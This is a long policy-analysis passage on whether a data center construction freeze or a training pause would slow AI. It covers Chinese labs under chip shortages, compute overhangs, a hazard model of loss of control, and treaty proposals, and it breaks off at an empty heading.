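Andy Masley, who writes about data centers and worries about advanced AI, doubts that anything short of a national moratorium with strong export controls would slow AI much. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a single state banning data centers for a year would delay AI by 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked projects elsewhere. Masley also argues that most restrictions affect inference more than training, which happens at perhaps a dozen large campuses, so AI would become slower and more expensive for the public while the strongest models kept improving. He does consider a national freeze with strict export controls "within the window of possibly good governance".

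The bill's supporters also have an answer to the complaint that a delay is useless unless somebody uses the time. The freeze ends only when Congress has set up federal review of AI products, so lawmakers and the industry would both have a reason to get it done. The review system could keep reducing risk long after the delay ended. However, the industry would have just as strong a reason to push Congress to repeal the freeze instead.

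The export ban is also supposed to help with foreign competition, since other countries could get American chips by passing similar laws. Without the ban, the United States would quickly lose its lead during a freeze. About a quarter of the world's leading AI clusters were abroad in 2025, and if foreign compute tripled in a year while American compute stood still, the two would be about equal. With the ban, other countries would have to rely on chips they already had or could make without American technology.

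## Chinese AI labs and progress under a compute shortage

A construction freeze could leave not only idle chips but also a software overhang, if researchers keep finding methods whose full benefits appear only on larger machines. No large country has frozen data center construction, so the closest real case is China, whose AI labs have worked for years with limited access to advanced American chips.

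### The size of the shortage

Estimates of the American lead in total compute range from five to nine times. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives nine. The writer Dan Wang gives about seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts the current figure at six, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses five.

The models a lab can train depend on its share of its country's compute. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenAI has 5–10% of the world's advanced compute, while the Chinese lab DeepSeek has barely 1%. In Parrack's comparison of a leading American lab with a Chinese counterpart, the gap is smaller, at about 3.5 times.

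Export controls are only part of the reason Chinese labs are short of compute. Brookings also points to a lack of capital, especially among startups. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Lifting the controls would therefore not give every Chinese lab as many chips as it could use.

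More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips also ended up in China despite the controls, according to SemiAnalysis data reported in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). If those chips did as much computing per watt as the ones OpenAI added in 2025, they would equal about 1.5 million H100s, nearly as many as OpenAI had at the end of that year. Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, which US rules allowed until November 2026.

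World AI compute has been more than tripling each year, so Chinese labs could have stayed within a factor of nine of their rivals' compute only if their own was growing quickly too. They had less compute, but they never faced the complete stop in growth that a strict construction freeze would impose.

### How far behind the models stayed

DeepSeek's R1 model briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to a Stanford report quoted by Futurism. By March 2026 the top American model led by 2.7% on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences between their answers. Bloomberg Intelligence found a larger gap, which averaged 10–15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, but it was published by China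 Daily, a state newspaper with a reason to favor a small gap.

These percentages come from different tests and don't convert neatly into time, so estimates in months are more useful here. The AI Futures Project puts the lag at three to six months, Parrack at a few, and Wang at six to nine. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, which matches the top of Wang's range.

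The Chinese labs' lag of well under a year looks surprisingly small given how much less compute they have. This is partly because research speed grows more slowly than compute. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times faster, because parallel experiments partly duplicate each other.

But even at that rate, a Chinese lab should fall more than five months further behind its American rival every year, and the lag doesn't seem to have grown that fast. Something else must have helped the Chinese labs. Followers have an easier job than leaders because they already know which approaches work, and they can read published research and copy the leaders.

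### Home-grown gains and copied ones

The main way to copy a model is distillation, which means training one model on answers generated by a more capable one. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts do not think distillation is the only explanation for the narrowing gap, and that the labs have also become more efficient.

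The clearest recent claim of a home-grown efficiency gain comes from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). Its GLM-5.4, released on November 23, 2026, is based on an earlier 750-billion-parameter model. By the company's own account, a new design makes it as good as models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would be a saving of roughly 2.7 to 4 times in size, though training cost depends on more than a model's size.

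Z.AI's plans for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, show that it still depends on scale and on other companies' models. Despite the new design, Z.AI wants a much larger model, with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Z.AI missed its planned November release partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

Nobody has published a credible estimate of how much each of the two kinds of gain contributed. The delay suggests that copying mattered a good deal to at least one leading lab. Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt distillation. It competes with these labs and so has an interest in the outcome, but it would have little reason to care if distillation didn't help them.

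The Chinese case is a limited guide to an American freeze. American labs would start with far more compute, but they would have no stronger foreign models to copy. Because Chinese labs can copy such models, their progress under scarcity probably overstates how well software research alone can replace hardware.

### What Moonshot expects to lose

Moonshot, the lab that makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. The Business Times reported on November 26 that Moonshot expects this interval to stretch to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. A US rule that took effect a week earlier requires licenses for large-scale remote access to advanced American chips. The article relies on unnamed sources, and the slowdown it describes is a forecast.

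If doubling the interval between releases halved Moonshot's rate of progress, the company would fall another six months behind its American rivals every year. The effect could be smaller, since each release might bring a bigger improvement after a longer wait. Still, Moonshot evidently doesn't expect better methods to make up for the lost computing power.

Moonshot would also be in a worse position than an American lab under a construction freeze, because the new rule could take away machines Moonshot is using now, while the freeze would only stop the American lab from adding more.

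The chips are unlikely to sit idle until Moonshot can use them. When a rule blocks one user but leaves the data centers running, the chips tend to go to someone else. Nanos and colleagues report that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and according to a headline in The Business Times, Asian data centers are approaching American customers instead. The rental price of Nvidia's B300, a recent chip, fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24.

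### Has any lab come out of a shortage?

The best test of a software overhang would be whether a lab leapt ahead when it suddenly got a lot more compute after a few years with too little, but there is no clean example of this.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, comes nearest. The model impressed people in Silicon Valley, and within days Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking export rules. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used others in Thailand, probably for training. The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Chinese companies are not allowed to buy.

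If Kratsios is right, a lab that had been short of compute got some of the best chips available and soon produced a very strong model. He did not say when the chips arrived or how many there were. He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build K3. Either the chips or the distillation would help explain K3's performance. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. The performance gap had already begun to close before K3 appeared, after Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a ranking for agentic coding, so K3 does not stand out as a sudden break.

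A US rule that allows some exports of Nvidia's H200, an older chip, could have provided a larger supply. The think tank IFP estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, giving Chinese labs about four times as much new computing power as China could manufacture that year. That figure was a maximum, and US customers had priority.

The American lead in compute may now shrink, depending on export rules. Rhodium Group projects that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licenses, would double the lead to 12 times in 2027. Under looser rules that let Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud providers, the lead would peak at seven times and fall to five or three times by 2030. Even under the looser rules, Chinese companies would gain the extra compute over several years, so their progress would be a poor test of what happens when a lot of compute becomes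 available suddenly.

### How much progress appears only at scale

For a software overhang to build up, new methods have to be of little use on existing machines and of great use on larger ones. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple way to see the difference. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms, *T* the training compute and *C* the resulting capability. The usual assumption is

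C = A × T

so that a better algorithm helps at any scale. The appendix contrasts this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here a better algorithm helps only until *A* reaches *T*. Beyond that point, further improvements don't help until compute grows. Suppose *A* and *T* both start at 1, researchers make algorithms four times better during a freeze, and compute then rises fourfold.

| | Algorithms help at any scale | Algorithms need matching compute |
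|---|---|---|
| Capability before the freeze | 1 | 1 |
| At the end of the freeze | 4 | 1 |
| After compute rises fourfold | 16 | 16 |
| Size of the jump | 4 times | 16 times |

Both cases end at 16. In the first, developers get part of the gain during the freeze, and in the second they get it all at once.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides the best evidence on which case is closer to reality. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues set out to explain a well-known estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. This implies that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites.

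The researchers first took a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and removed improvements such as better optimizers and normalization one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Removing most of these improvements less than doubled the compute needed. Even after adding gains they had not tested, such as those from better data, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in compute efficiency at small scale.

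They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributes a further factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements included, the total is about 3,360. The switch to Transformers and the better balance, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

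That is a long extrapolation. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget was about a million times the compute at which their fitted curves begin, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. They did not test data selection themselves, and they stopped at 2023, before reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning became important. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 figure, had found that changing slopes had a negligible effect. The direct experiments are better evidence on this point than the earlier statistical fit, but they don't show how large the effect is for current models.

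Improvements in algorithms normally contribute a factor of about 2.8 a year to AI progress. If 88% of that, on a logarithmic scale, depended on growing compute, they would contribute a factor of only 1.13 during a one-year hardware freeze. By a rough calculation, the freeze would then delay progress by more than 11 months, compared with about seven if algorithms kept improving at their usual rate.

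The remaining factor of 2.5 would be missing until compute caught up. If all of it then arrived at once, a threefold jump in compute would increase effective compute about 7.5 times. That is close to an upper limit for a one-year freeze, because it assumes that researchers keep finding methods for large machines without such machines to test them on.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute make some methods harder to discover as well as harder to use, because a method that is transformative at large scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test. They conclude that energy shortages or regulation could slow algorithmic progress substantially. If so, a freeze on data center construction would gain more time and leave a smaller software overhang when it ended.

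A compute shortage may also reduce the overhang by changing which methods researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found so many methods that favor large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If they expected no growth, they would have more reason to look for methods that help on the machines they have. Z.AI's work on GLM-5.4 fits this pattern. Labs can use such gains immediately, so the gains do not accumulate until more compute arrives.

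### Can researchers replace experiments?

If a lab can't get more compute for experiments, it might hire more researchers, or use AI as researchers, and have them choose experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and fitted the equation

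ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

*K* is research compute, *H* is staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use σ% more of it per employee. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a lab short of one can largely use the other instead. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and more researchers help little without more compute.

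They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. But in this model, an experiment needs the same amount of compute however large the leading models become. In a second version, they counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each lab had enough compute to run, and the estimate dropped to −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

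Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Even if the second estimate is right, a freeze would not necessarily slow research. When the largest training runs stop growing, a frontier-sized experiment stops needing more compute, so a lab with a fixed amount of compute can run as many as before. It would run fewer only if it moved machines from experiments to training or to serving paying customers, which a company short of compute might well do. In the first model, a freeze slows research somewhat because research compute stops growing, although more researchers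 could make up for much of the loss.

Other forecasters assume something in between. The AI Futures Model, which projects a long delay if compute growth stops in 2027, relies on interviews and surveys suggesting that ten times more experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. Later theoretical work leaves the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that a shortage of experiment compute could limit progress but does not include this in its model.

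### The software that a freeze leaves alone

Some of what makes AI useful lies outside the model. A coding agent, for example, is a model plus a program that lets it open files, run commands and check the results. People can improve that program, the model's instructions and the tools it uses without training a new model. A data center moratorium limits training and large-scale inference, but it can hardly stop these improvements.

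The possible gains are considerable. The same model can score very differently on software tests depending on the program around it, and in early tests, written instructions for particular tasks raised agents' success rates by roughly 16 percentage points. Automatic checking also helps when a model can try a problem more than once. If a model solves a problem half the time and a reliable checker can recognize a correct answer, two independent attempts will produce one 75% of the time, and five attempts will do so 97% of the time.

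People who take this view expect a freeze to achieve less than its supporters hope, because AI agents would keep getting more useful for years. They may be right, but most of these gains would add little to an overhang, because people would use them as soon as they became available.

The gains also require some compute. Each extra attempt uses more inference, and developers have to run an agent many times to find out whether a change helped. In a freeze, they would compete for that inference with a growing number of paying customers. But these experiments use far less compute than training a frontier model, so a freeze would slow this work much less than it would slow training.

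Tools that current models can't use well are a more likely source of overhang. For instance, large teams of agents may not work reliably until models are more capable. During a freeze, developers could build and refine the software for managing such teams, then connect it to a stronger model as soon as one is ready. The first model trained after the freeze might then be useful or dangerous in more ways than its training alone would suggest.

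A freeze might also push researchers away from large language models. Companies with plenty of money and staff but no way to add compute would have more reason to try approaches that need less of it. If one worked, a data center built for large language models could run it at enormous scale, much as in the original meaning of overhang. But testing most alternatives would also require GPUs, and so far researchers have found it hard to beat the Transformer even with plenty of GPUs.

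## A model of what happens after a pause ends

AI may advance faster after a delay than it would have without one, but that alone doesn't make the delay dangerous. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both the risk of catastrophe and how late AI arrives. Part of the paper deals with a developer that comes out of a pause with more compute than it had before, as people who raise the overhang objection predict.

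### Eighteen months of development

The model covers what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period. This period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan measures capability, *F*, on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A lab that never pauses goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

The lab's compute, *K*, doubles every six months. Half of it goes to capability research, which includes training stronger models, 5% goes to safety research, and the remaining 45% serves customers. Capability rises at the rate

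dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where *x* is the share of compute in capability research. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. The term φ(F) is the productivity of research when the lab's best model has capability *F*. It rises tenfold over the period, because the models themselves do more and more of the research.

Compute grows eightfold in 18 months, so research is about 28 times (10 × √8) as fast at the end as at the start. The lab needs 15.1 months to reach the halfway point, *F* = 0.5, and 2.9 more to finish.

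These inputs are judgments, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe for a lab that never slows down come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the square root and the tenfold rise in productivity for illustration. Others put the danger much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5–10%. The model is therefore more useful for showing what makes a pause helpful or harmful than for predicting how likely a catastrophe is.

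### State hazard and step hazard

Gan uses "catastrophe" to mean an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard rate is the chance per month that this happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard rate over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

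The hazard has two sources. State hazard comes from an existing model and accumulates each month that the model exists. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with each unit of capability gained. The distinction comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) illustrates it by contrasting asteroid strikes, whose total risk grows for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, with the creation of the first superintelligence, which would bring a single spike of risk. Some writers call step hazard "transition risk".

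In the model, the two combine as follows:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here *h* is the state hazard per month and *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability. *S* is the lab's stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards by the same proportion. For a lab that never pauses, Gan assumes that each hazard contributes half of the danger and that three-quarters of the danger comes after the halfway point.

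If a lab only slows down, it spends more months at each level of capability, which adds state hazard. Its total step hazard stays the same, because it still has to cover the whole distance from 0 to 1. Slowing down therefore reduces risk only if safety research makes progress in the extra time. In Gan's example, a rule cuts capability research from 50% of the lab's compute to 7.7%, which delays the end of the period by a year. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

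### A year's pause in which nobody learns anything

A training pause can have a different result, because the lab's compute keeps growing during the pause. To isolate this effect, Gan supposes that capability research stops for 12 months and that safety research achieves nothing. When the pause ends, the lab again uses half of its compute for capability research, but it now has four times as much compute as before.

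Suppose the pause starts immediately. While the lab waits, its existing model adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard. After the pause, the lab advances faster than it would have otherwise, which lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.201. The total falls from 1.386 to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.72 points, from 75% to about 70%.

The lab spends the pause with its weakest and safest model. Faster progress afterward lowers the risk because the lab spends less time with the most dangerous models. With four times the compute, it at first works twice as fast as it would have at the same capability without a pause. The advantage shrinks to 35% by the end. The lab gets from 0 to 1 in 11.2 months instead of 18.

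The whole benefit comes from the overhang. If the lab's compute had also stopped growing for the year, the lab would have followed its old path exactly one year late. The pause would then have added only the 0.0282 from waiting, raising the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. On these assumptions, a useless pause is safer with an overhang than without one, the opposite of what the objection predicts.

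Whether a pause lowers the risk depends on when it starts, because a lab that stops later has to wait with a more dangerous model. For a pause that starts at month 12.8, the risk added by waiting equals the risk avoided later, and any pause that starts after that raises the overall risk. A pause starting at month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. When Gan repeats the calculation with a takeoff period of 36 months, an immediate pause still lowers the risk, but only by 2.3 points, and pauses that start after month 30 raise it.

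Two further assumptions favor hurrying. One is that the earliest models are much less dangerous to keep around than the last ones. If state hazard were the same at every level of capability, only the total time would matter, and a useless pause would always raise the risk by delaying the end. The second assumption is that the danger stops when *F* reaches 1, perhaps because an AI of that capability, if still under control, can help align its successors. Someone who expects the worst danger to begin at that point has less reason to want the lab to get there quickly.

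### When faster progress is riskier

In this model, a lab that advances twice as fast faces twice the step hazard per month for half as many months, so its speed doesn't change the total hazard. Gan acknowledges that faster progress after a pause could add risk if step hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, and calls this "the overhang worry".

People who raise the overhang objection generally believe that the same gain in capability is more dangerous when it happens faster, for example in one month rather than a year. This would be true if developers need time to correct each model before they build the next, as Belrose argued.

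The model's equations also show how strong this effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of a pause. Suppose step hazard per month is proportional to speed raised to some power, and the hazards for a lab that never pauses are unchanged. An exponent of 1 gives the published result, in which an immediate 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. With an exponent of 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard per month, so each gain in capability carries twice as much danger. The same pause then adds about 0.287 of step hazard, more than the 0.201 of state hazard it saves, and the probability of catastrophe rises by about 2.7 points. The pause makes no difference to the risk when the exponent is about 1.6. These figures are not in Gan's paper, and nobody has measured the true exponent, so the model can't settle whether catching up is dangerous.

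Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a similar exponent in a more general model of dangerous technology. Their hazard rate is

δ = constant × A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ × x^β

where *A* is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it advances, and *x* falls as society gives up more consumption for safety. Dividing by the speed gives the hazard for each unit of progress, which varies with speed to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed has no effect on it.

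Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain this neutral case by treating each new technology as an experiment whose risk doesn't depend on how many others are under way. Stopping for good can lower the total risk by avoiding later experiments, but running them sooner only changes their dates. A lab catching up after a pause runs the same experiments it would have run without the pause, in less time. It faces more total risk only if experiments are riskier when run close together.

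Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this possibility in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. There may then be a best speed, above which further acceleration does more harm than good, but it is still greater than zero as long as existing technology poses any danger. In the abstract, they add that the safest growth rate "may easily be high".

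The business newsletter 2PM goes too far in taking the paper as a rebuttal of calls to pause technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are writing about technology as a whole, in a society that can spend more on safety as it gets richer. They warn that their simplest result applies only when everything that affects the risk speeds up together. In one of their examples, technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, while safety measures improve at a fixed pace regardless of technology, so speeding up technology enough makes a catastrophe certain. If AI safety depends mainly on how many years people have worked on it, this example is closer to the truth than their general model, and rapid catching up would be harmful.

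*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. The end of the pause might bring "explosive advances in AI". In an extreme case, the pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run dangerous AI, which no government could then control. Bostrom does not model any of this or estimate how likely it is.

Bostrom's paper models when people alive today should want superintelligence, given that about 170,000 people die every day and advanced AI might save many of them. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the necessary capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it. Researchers would learn most during that pause because they could then study the system that would be deployed.

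The finding that late pauses raise the risk assumes that safety research achieves nothing, so it doesn't conflict with this. Gan also considers a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge stops being useful. In that case, the best time to start a year-long pause for safety research moves from the beginning to month 9.2.

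When safety research works, it affects the probability of catastrophe far more than the overhang does. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard, a figure chosen to match another judgment by the AI Futures Project. Under this assumption, a lab that pauses for a year at month 1.5 and moves its capability research compute to safety cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 20%. When the pause did nothing for safety, faster progress afterward changed the probability by only about 5 points.

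### Applying the research equation to a construction freeze

Gan does not model a construction freeze, but the same research equation can be used to compare one with a training pause. A freeze holds *K* constant while research continues. The calculation below, which is not part of the published results, assumes that the freeze lasts the first 12 months of the takeoff period and that the lab keeps half of its compute in capability research.

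In the equation, getting from *F* = 0 to *F* = 1 takes a fixed amount of research effort, however the lab spreads it over time. One unit of effort is a month of research with the compute the lab had at the start. If compute has grown fourfold, one calendar month provides √4 = 2 units. The units exclude the extra help from better AI models because φ(F) already includes it.

1. **The total effort.** When compute doubles every six months, research speed doubles every 12. Over 18 months without a freeze, the lab provides (12 / ln 2) × (2^1.5 − 1) = 31.7 units. This is the amount it needs in every case.

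2. **The frozen year.** With compute fixed at its starting level, 12 months provide 12 units. Without the freeze, they would have provided 17.3. The lab still needs 19.7 units.

3. **After the freeze.** Suppose compute jumps by a factor *J* when the freeze ends and then doubles every six months again. The remaining time in months, *u*, satisfies √J × (12 / ln 2) × (2^(u/12) − 1) = 19.7.

If factories made all the withheld chips and they all start up at once, *J* is 4, the remaining work takes 7.8 months, and the period ends at about month 19.8. If nobody stockpiled any chips and growth merely resumes, *J* is 1, the work takes 13.1 months, and the period ends at about month 25.1.

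A training pause leaves all 31.7 units to do after the first year, but the lab then has four times its original compute. It needs another 11.2 months and finishes at about month 23.2. This matches the 5.2-month delay that Gan reports for a pause at the start.

| | Jump in compute | End of the period | Delay | Speed of progress at the end | Time from halfway to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | None | Month 18.0 | None | Normal | 2.9 months |
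| Freeze, all withheld compute stockpiled | 4 times | Month 19.8 | 1.8 months | 11% faster | 2.6 months |
| Freeze, two-thirds stockpiled | 3 times | Month 20.7 | 2.7 months | 1% faster | 2.9 months |
| Freeze, one-third stockpiled | 2 times | Month 22.2 | 4.2 months | 10% slower | 3.3 months |
| Freeze, none stockpiled | None | Month 25.1 | 7.1 months | 25% slower | 4.0 months |
| Training pause | 4 times | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months | 35% faster | 2.1 months |

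### Why a larger stockpile buys less time

During the freeze, the lab falls behind by the same amount whether or not anyone is storing chips. After 12 months it has reached a capability of 0.18, which it would otherwise have reached at month 9.1, so it is 2.9 months behind. After the freeze, the delay depends on the stockpile. If all the withheld compute starts up, the lab makes up more than a month. If none does, the lab keeps working with a quarter of the compute it would have had, and the delay grows to 7.1 months.

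People sometimes argue both that a freeze would achieve almost nothing and that it would cause a dangerous surge. A large stockpile makes both outcomes more likely. Without one, a freeze causes a considerably longer delay, and progress afterwards is slower than it would have been. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the same freeze would produce both the long delay expected without a stockpile and the rapid progress expected with one.

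The surge is also smaller than you would expect from the fourfold jump in compute. Research speed doubles on the day the freeze ends, but part of that increase only restores the speed the lab would have had without the freeze. By the end of the period, progress is only 11% faster than normal. After a training pause it is 35% faster, because the lab has done no capability research for a year and so reaches each level of capability much later, when it has much more compute.

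Progress after the freeze is faster than normal at a given level of capability only if at least about 62% of the withheld compute is ready and starts up at once. With less than that, every later step takes longer than it would have without a freeze. In the earlier example of a one-year US freeze, buyers stopped taking deliveries after three months, and only about a third of the withheld compute was in storage. Even a complete stockpile could start up in full on the first day only if the buildings and power were ready too.

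By RobertM's test, a pause does net harm if safety researchers would know less when AI reached a given level than they would have without the pause. The table allows a rough version of this test. A freeze with a complete stockpile gives researchers about 2.1 more months before the halfway point and 0.3 fewer months after it. If safety research depends on time rather than compute, researchers would end up worse off only if a month in the second half were worth more than about seven times as much as a month in the first. For a training pause, the threshold is about seven and a half times.

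Late months may well be more useful for safety research than early ones, since researchers can then study more capable models and use them as assistants. But in the case where Gan assumes that safety research becomes more productive, its productivity only triples over the whole period. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress once researchers have the final system to study, which could make the last months much more valuable. If so, a short pause at that stage would protect those months better than avoiding an earlier freeze would.

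### Spending the extra compute on safety

A lab with a compute overhang doesn't have to use it to go faster. After a year-long training pause, the lab's compute has grown fourfold, so it could follow its original path exactly one year late with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. Gan calls this a "replay". The lab could put the rest into safety research or use some of it to serve customers.

In the most cautious version, the lab spends the whole pause on safety research and then puts all its spare compute into safety during the replay. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the probability of catastrophe falls to 2%. But customers receive nothing for 30 months, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

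A construction freeze leaves a lab less room to move compute to safety. Even if all the withheld compute arrived at once, the lab would need about 36% of its compute for capability research to match its normal pace at each level. It could move about 14% of its compute to safety without falling further behind. If less than 62% of the withheld compute were in storage, the lab would have no spare compute unless it slowed down.

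To require a replay, a regulator would have to check how labs were using their compute. Large training runs are fairly easy to tell apart from serving customers, but Gan notes that safety research is harder to tell apart from capability research. Many experiments that make a model easier to understand or control could also help a lab build a stronger one.

### What could change the freeze results

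Compute growth is an input in both the pause and freeze scenarios. The compute available to Gan's lab doubles every six months whatever the regulator does, and the freeze calculation assumes how much of the withheld compute is in storage. Neither accounts for chipmakers cutting production when customers stop buying. The freeze calculation also assumes that compute growth returns to its old rate afterward. Growth could be faster for a time if builders had prepared extra power, or slower if factories had closed production lines.

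The lab might also shift compute from serving customers to research. If it stopped serving customers during the freeze and put 95% of its compute into capability research, it would be less than half a month behind schedule after a year. Giving up all its customers would ruin most companies, but a lab could free some compute by raising prices or limiting use. This would make the freeze less effective and leave the lab with less to catch up on afterward.

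The model also leaves out rivals' reactions. Gan represents competition only as a limit on how late each level of capability may arrive, and leaves races and international agreements to other papers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival. If only that country froze construction and nobody stockpiled chips, the 7.1-month delay could use up most or all of its lead. Its government might then end the freeze early, or its labs might do less safety research to keep up.

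The research equation has no minimum amount of compute for training a stronger model, so a lab with fixed compute improves more slowly but never has to stop. If some advances require a training run that existing machines can't complete, the lab would fall further behind during the freeze and might jump further when new machines arrived. A software overhang would have a similar effect. The model assumes that every research advance helps immediately, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important past improvements helped much more on large machines.

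The calculation gives dates and speeds but not a new probability of catastrophe. If nobody stockpiled chips, the lab would spend longer at every level of capability. That would add state hazard if safety research achieved nothing, but it could greatly reduce the total hazard if researchers used the time well. With a complete stockpile, the lab would spend more time with weak models and slightly less with strong ones. Whether that was safer would depend on how productive safety research was and how sharply step hazard rose with speed, and there are no good measurements of either.

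## Treaty proposals that would prevent or destroy a stockpile

Some people who want to slow AI agree that spare compute could make the end of a slowdown dangerous, and have proposed ways to deal with it. The most detailed proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to hold back AI development, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends the plan but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it.

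### A pause in which compute keeps growing

Governments would first need to know where the chips are. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and look for large data centers, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The countries would then move the chips to licensed data centers, where each side's inspectors could check what the other is doing.

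Companies keep training better models, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stays for several years at models about as capable as the best human experts. Chip production continues throughout, and the new chips are used to serve customers or run safety research. This growing supply of chips creates the kind of overhang that people expect from a training pause.

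Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, points out that compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes a takeoff about five times faster. The table applies this estimate to a takeoff that would have lasted a year without the agreement. The last column assumes a smaller effect, taken from Gan's model of pauses, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute.

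| When the agreement collapses | Growth in compute | Length of takeoff, AI Futures Project's estimate | Length of takeoff, square-root assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 5 times | 4 months | 5 months |
| After 3 years | 100 times | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| After 10 years | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 days |

The shortest times are hard to believe, because some experiments take a fixed amount of time no matter how many chips a company has. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives a less extreme example in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He says a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033.

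### How each country could destroy the other's compute

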